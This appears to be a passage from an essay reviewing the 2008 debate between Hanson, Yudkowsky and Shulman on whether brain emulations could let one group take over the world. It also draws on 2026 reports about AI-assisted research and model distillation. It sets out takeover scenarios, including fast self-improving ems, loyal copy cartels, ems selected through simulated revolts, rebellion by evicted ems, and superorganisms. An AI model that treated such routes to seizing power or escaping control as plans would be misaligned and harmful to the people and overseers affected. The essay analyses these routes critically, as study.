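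If he was right that anyone able to make ems a thousand times cheaper could also upgrade them, Shulman's model is too cautious, because it includes more researchers but not better ones. That inference is open to doubt, because removing surplus detail from a simulation is a different skill from improving a mind, just as a sound engineer can compress a recording of a symphony without being able to compose a better one. A stronger reason to expect upgrades is that a project could alter a copy, test it and start again from the original, which nobody can do with a living brain.

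### A lead of one day

On 27 November, in "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky described how a short lead might be enough to pull away. Most of the post concerns molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build things atom by atom. A nanotech factory that could copy itself would not have to wait for suppliers, so its owner might grow without relying on the rest of the economy. But Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology could also arrive gradually and fairly safely. Factories might make 50% of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%, with many countries advancing together. The first country with self-copying factories would still have to design weapons for them to build.

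Yudkowsky argues that ems would make a world with full nanotechnology less stable. He imagines that one team in that world gets sane, working ems a day before its rivals, whose ems still have seizures and memory faults. Nanotech computers run the first ems at 10,000 times human speed, so an hour of calendar time gives them about a year to work on their own software. By the end of that hour, they might run at 100,000 times human speed. The next hour would give them about ten years, and by the end of it they might reach a million times human speed and start making themselves smarter. Even without these improvements, the one-day lead would give them 27 years to think.

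The team could publish its methods so that everyone advances together, but it would have to trust that no partner was holding back a trick that made ems ten times faster. Yudkowsky gives a milder example, in which a state learns to make ems think 50% faster fifty minutes before its rivals do. For ems running at 10,000 times human speed, fifty minutes is nearly a year of thinking, long enough to find more improvements. Today a laboratory result like that changes little until somebody builds a new chip factory. In a world where factories can rebuild anything immediately and ems do the research, he thought such a result could set off a military crisis.

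Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought somebody with computers that powerful would build a dangerous AI first. He also said the argument would not hold if ems arrived while computers were still slow. The first good ones might then run at a hundredth of human speed, and a lead of a day, or even much longer, would give their makers no special advantage. When Hanson asked whether the scenario relied on very fast local manufacturing, Yudkowsky said it did not, and that it depended on how much computing was already available. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanotech computers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough.

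### Self-sufficiency and cheap computers

Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky", posted the same day, reprints parts of an essay he wrote in 1999. It argues that futurists habitually imagine small, self-sufficient groups. They picture colonies in space that support themselves and factories that make everything they need from raw materials. Colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build than space colonies, yet hardly anyone wants to build them. Hanson suspects that people still think of the ideal community as a small tribe that provides for itself. Isolated groups do become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and remain far ahead.

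Hanson thought the idea that one group could suddenly outgrow the world made the same mistake. For that to happen, progress in some field would have to depend only on advances within it, a small group would have to be able to keep producing those advances, and progress in that field would have to be enough by itself to take over the world. In the comments, Hanson added that automation need not make production local, since each group might automate one part of the work and ship the results to the others. Yudkowsky pointed to computers, which mostly do their own calculations instead of sending each one to a distant specialist machine, though he admitted this proved nothing. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing were both old enough to be reasonably well adapted to present conditions, and he doubted anyone knew which way future conditions would push them.

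The argument from trade works well against Engelbart, who depended on outside chips, programmers and funding. It is weaker against Shulman's project, which makes its own researchers and might soon have more of them than the rest of its field. The project would still need chips and electricity, but in Shulman's model it improves its software on existing computers. It needs those computers for only a few weeks if the returns to research are high, but for years if they are low.

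The two sides nearly agree about hardware overhang. In "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November, Hanson conceded that it could make one group enormously rich and that the group could use its wealth "as they saw fit." He thought the transition could go fairly smoothly if cheap computers were the last of the required technologies to arrive. Shulman's equation leads to the same conclusion. If the project can afford only a hundred ems at first, the doubling time with proportional returns rises from 2.5 days to 69 years. The pace of growth then depends on the falling price of computers, which benefits rivals too.

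### Research returns, leads and leaks in today's AI

Nobody can measure these quantities for ems, but AI developers now use AI in their own research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

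In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own. The interview and the October report can both be right, since AI might speed up many tasks while the slowest ones still limit overall progress. Kavukcuoglu also has reasons to sound enthusiastic about his company's new products.

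Either way, Shulman's feedback begins only when the supply of skilled people stops limiting research, and that supply evidently still limited research at Google DeepMind. The October finding is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after that point, and even weaker evidence about ems. AI systems have taken over research tasks gradually, but a working em could do everything its original could do from the first day, so an em project would skip most of the stage that AI labs are in now.

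The evidence on lead time supports Hanson more clearly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on its index of model ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous large model, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. A developer can catch up from well behind within months. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, and the leader in Shulman's scenario would keep its best ems to itself.

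Know-how also leaks through *distillation*, in which developers train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. The 2008 debate did not discuss this. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a model made by Alibaba. A US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

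Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily will depend on other people's breakthroughs. It helps a follower stay close to the leader more than it helps the follower overtake. Still, it weakens Yudkowsky's point about software firms that sell services and keep their code private, because a rival can train its own model on the outputs of an AI company's services.

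An em project would probably leak less this way. A competitor could not rebuild a scanned brain from books the em wrote, and Shulman's project would not reveal that an em had written them. Theft would be the greater danger, since anyone who stole a copy of an em engineer would get what that engineer knew about making ems.

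## Whether emulations, their owners and states would keep the peace

In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) claimed that no leader could take over unless there was a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Shulman thought ems would make such a cartel easy to form. Cartels usually break up because each member gains by cheating the others, but a project that copied a few people with the same ideology would have millions of workers who all started with the same aims. They could buy up computers in several countries, lobby governments and hire people to act for them in the physical world.

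Shulman also described a version in which a government scans only able and loyal people. It tests copies of them to destruction, inspects their digital brains and regularly restores them from old backups so that their values cannot drift. Some of the copies run military robots and watch the population, which makes rebellion hopeless. Others work at thousands or millions of times human speed to improve the ems, until the state can extend its control to the rest of the planet.

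Hanson answered that a profit-seeking project would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight, or ideologues split into factions. He could imagine how an economically powerful Stalin might run an em project, and suggested they all agree to avoid that.

The comparison with twins is weak because twins have separate memories all their lives, whereas new copies share every memory up to the moment of copying, and the project can restore both to that point the same day. Factions are a better comparison, since people who agree on nearly everything still fight over who leads. Shulman replied that the copies would know how much a split would harm them, and could vote on disputes and enforce the result on one another.

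Shulman also doubted that governments would leave the matter to profit-seeking firms. He argued that ems would push wages below what a human needs to live on and upset the military balance. They would also outnumber human voters, so democracies would have to deny them the vote or hand over power. He thought any US or Chinese president who understood this would very probably nationalize the firm, and that governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are good only for war, while firms and nations would adopt ems to cut costs. A comment in the original thread at Overcoming Bias added that governments already let electronics develop largely unregulated. However, Shulman's prediction covers only presidents who understand the issues, and a president might understand them too late.

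### The Alices and the Bobs

The next day, in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman considered the ems a market would produce. He accepted Hanson's assumption that owners would copy ems until wages barely covered the rent on their hardware. An investor would pay to train one em and then copy it. The trained copies would outbid the untrained ones for hardware, and the owners would *evict* the losers by removing them from the machines they ran on. Most ems would therefore be poor and expect to die this way soon.

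In Shulman's example, a Google server farm houses millions of copies of Alice, all programmers who specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who know the new language, do the work more cheaply. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them all. They can accept eviction or use politics and violence to get the capital they need to survive, perhaps with help from other ems who expect the same fate.

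Shulman thought either choice would damage Hanson's scenario. If the Alices fight, the owners will probably lose their wealth, because numbers, ability and weapons matter more in a fight than legal title. If the Alices accept death without fighting, then somebody has found a way to make whole populations of ems that obedient, and could use such ems to build a singleton.

Hanson replied in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap" that people with ordinary personalities in poor cultures had accepted mass slavery, starvation, the killing of unproductive old people and even genocide. Most of those cultures were not totalitarian. This is less reassuring than he suggests, because the people who accepted these things were often not the victims, and slaves did revolt.

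Hanson also expected lenders to plan ahead. Some might have to promise ems a retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual world. An em running at a thousandth of human speed needs roughly a thousandth of the computing, so Google could retire a million Alices for about the price of running a thousand at human speed. But he thought em cultures that rarely revolted even without such promises would have a competitive advantage.

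He listed several cheaper precautions:

- Build in hardware that tracks and disables an em's body, like an anti-theft device in a car.
- Bring in better versions slowly, so that the ems they replace do not all rebel at once.
- Keep copies that will become obsolete together on hardware in different places.
- Train each clan of copies in several skills, so that losing one market does not end the clan.
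- Choose ems that have never revolted, even in simulated revolts.
- Let other copies of the same em own the bodies and pull the plug.

Hanson did not know which would work best, but he bet that something would.

### From repossession to conquest

An owner might control ems well enough to repossess the machines they run on, but not well enough to use them for conquest. To repossess a machine, the owner only has to switch off something it already controls, but a conqueror needs ems that will take risks and use their initiative against people defending their own machines and territory. Several of Hanson's precautions work by keeping ems from acting together, so they would be useless in an army, where ems would have to coordinate.

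The simulated revolts are more worrying because an owner who can use them to select ems that never rebel can also simulate an order to attack and keep the ems that obey. Ems may also think a thousand times faster than human police, so owners would probably need em police and would have to trust them. Shulman therefore seems right that Hanson's peaceful market would need some of the tools a conqueror would use. But if several states have equally loyal ems, none can expect an easy victory, so the danger still depends on how far ahead the leader is.

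Shulman pressed this point in the comments. He agreed that Hanson's methods could work, and asked how likely Hanson thought it was that a secret, Stalin-like state project with a six-month lead could use them to set up a singleton. Shulman saw no clear reason to put the chance below 1%. Hanson gave no figure in the printed exchange. He answered that repossessing bodies, as lenders now do with cars, and checking whether job candidates had a peaceful work history were not remotely enough to produce a totalitarian world. Those precautions may not be enough on their own, but Shulman had asked about a project that was trying to rule. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how this could happen, but that explaining it would take several posts.

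### Ems that will die for the group

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, set out part of such a model. Shulman argued that the market would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related ems that are each ready to die for the group's aims. An owner could save an em at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task and then delete it, which might multiply the em's output severalfold. The owner could also try different training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Both methods need ems that do not object to deletion. With wages close to the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let these ems outbid the others.

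Shulman cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere as evidence that some people would accept deletion. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Answering a survey is very different from facing deletion, but a project does not need typical people to accept it, since it can copy one good worker who does.

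Shulman's most alarming example is a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace its dead with saved copies once it built new hardware. To its members, the losses would be no worse than everyday deletion.

Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that people in a team or firm often share values, but people in a nation do so much less. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. An owner who keeps resetting them to a single version loses those improvements. Evolution has also long shaped people to form loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He thought ems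 could get most of the gains through property rights, contracts and trade, since an em can agree before copying that its life will end when it can no longer pay.

The loss of learning would hurt a business more than a police force or a garrison, whose copies could repeat much the same work each day. The Alices may all have agreed to eviction before Google made them, but that agreement would not ensure that they left peacefully.

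### Clans, retirees and docile workers

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that *Book Review* quotes, Hanson calls a clan of copies "a natural candidate unit for finance, reproduction, legal, liability, and political representation". He also expects ems to take deletion lightly, since a copy that ends while a thousand others continue may feel it is handing the work back to itself. Both ideas make an individual Alice less likely to fight. But a clan that already borrows and bargains as a group is also well placed to resist if all its members face eviction together.

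Hanson hopes humans will become the retirees of the em world. He thinks ems may let humans keep their property because both rely on the same laws and financial system, and because many ems will have social ties to humans. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objected on Econlib that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

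Caplan's figure is right only if there are about a hundred em generations a year, each with the same independent risk. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be forty generations a year and the combined risk would be 18%, which is still very high. In a later exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson said Caplan had misread him as offering more reassurance than he could.

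Caplan did not expect ems to rebel, because he thought owners would copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who never complain. In a 2016 summary of his views, also on Econlib, he wrote that humans would stay in charge of such ems. But if ems were psychologically human, he thought they would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met, because ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. Shulman had raised a similar worry in 2008, when he said that most genocides of the past century involved robbing and murdering a disproportionately prosperous minority.

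Caplan also asked why owners would not torture ems to make them work. Hanson had argued in the book that employers today rarely use pain, so it is probably not much use in advanced jobs. Caplan pointed out that free workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and fear motivated them powerfully. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* counts this among Caplan's three substantive objections. It seems a good one, because the way employers treat workers who can leave tells us little about how owners would treat slaves.

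Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the Slate Star Codex review, expected owners to go further and have ems "lobotomized and drugged" until they thought only about the task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that breaks make people more productive, that wandering minds notice hidden problems, and that workers who ignore office politics often lose out to those who don't. This is a good argument against Alexander's drugged ems and Caplan's robot-like ones. But if Hanson is right, revolt is also more likely, since workers who are good at office politics should be good at organising one. Drugged ems would be less likely to rebel, but also less likely to refuse an order to attack.

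### Miller's slow first em

James Miller's "Billion Dollar Bots", posted on the first day of the em debate, describes a scenario in which states would have years of warning. Miller thought a group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware at off-peak times for a thousand hours, long enough to prove that it had made an em. The em might think at a tenth of human speed. Firms and rich individuals would fund this at a loss for the prestige. Everyone would then expect falling computer prices to make ems cheap within their lifetimes.

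If ems transform the economy once $300,000 of hardware can run one at human speed, thinking must first become 100,000 times cheaper than in Miller's first em. That would give 33 years of warning if computer prices halve every two years, or 13 years if better software also cuts the cost a thousandfold.

Miller expected governments to spend trillions of dollars racing to build cheap ems. He feared that the US and Chinese militaries would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer to go slowly and make ems safe, but each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try, though he doubted it. Hanson wrote a week later that a big new technology makes a contest's outcome less certain, which helps whoever is behind. If so, a modest American lead might make China more willing to gamble.

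### Whether expecting a war creates one

Hanson complained that Miller, Shulman and Yudkowsky all assumed people would believe they were in a total war. In "Total Tech Wars" he argued that people can describe any new technology as a race, and any race as a war in which surrender is unacceptable and one side's gain is always the other's loss. He wrote that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists." He therefore asked why ems were more dangerous than other big technologies, and added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races they thought they had to win.

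Hanson's original post relied on self-interest to keep the powerful from destroying everyone else, but Shulman doubted that it would. Hanson took him to mean that a leading power would gain by killing everyone else, said his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Shulman answered that Hanson had misread him. He said a selfish ruler spares outsiders partly to trade with them or tax them, and loses that reason once their labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. He expected most winners to disarm their rivals and to kill only where necessary to stop them from catching up. Miller replied that he did find Shulman's claims plausible, and argued that war is rare today mostly because it is unprofitable. Hanson agreed that war could be profitable, but wanted reasons to think it would be in this scenario.

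Shulman's point does set ems apart from most inventions, which leave human labour worth something. It explains why a state might have less reason to keep the peace, but not why the state would expect to win.

Yudkowsky replied that whether one side can win everything depends on the technology. He described three possible situations:

| Situation | If developers keep secrets | If developers share |
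|---|---|---|
| Smooth progress | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steep progress | One pulls ahead through compound growth | Nobody dominates |
| Progress with cliffs | One can take over | One can still take over after a further discovery |

He thought that expecting a war could cause one only when progress is steep. He classed nanotechnology as steep and AI as having cliffs, but did not say where ems belonged. If Shulman's feedback works, ems probably belong with steep progress, because the project he describes gets ahead only while nobody else knows its design. In that case Hanson's warning is important, since frightened developers would keep secret the knowledge that, if shared, could prevent any of them from dominating.

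Miller suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were talking about different periods. Hanson claimed that no group would dominate soon after the first ems, while Yudkowsky was describing the time around an intelligence explosion. They could both be right if the explosion came many years after the first ems. Shulman, who thought fast ems might write a superhuman AI within a month, would not have expected such a gap.

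### A constitution for ems

In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if one group could take over. Hanson said that he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, and that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. But he worried that an AI project could provoke serious conflict by announcing plans to take over the world, even if it had no chance of succeeding.

Yudkowsky also thought that if minds could not improve themselves fast enough to take over, ems could still set up a shared constitution, in the form of a central operating system controlled by majority vote. He expected that without some central authority, rivals would waste most of the universe's resources on defence and on races to seize more, and nobody would be able to stop an owner from torturing captive minds on a private computer. Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what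 kind, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one.

Majority voting is a strange choice for people who can copy themselves, because whoever can afford the most copies would win. To prevent this, the constitution would have to limit copying or give each clan, meaning all the copies of one person, a single vote regardless of its size.

Shulman later proposed a way for states that distrust each other to enforce a treaty. Each state contributes loyal ems to joint inspection teams, which can look at everything in either country but send out only short, public messages. The inspectors are then reset to an earlier saved version, so they cannot take military secrets home. But states could not use this method to prevent a race to build the first ems, because the inspectors are themselves ems.
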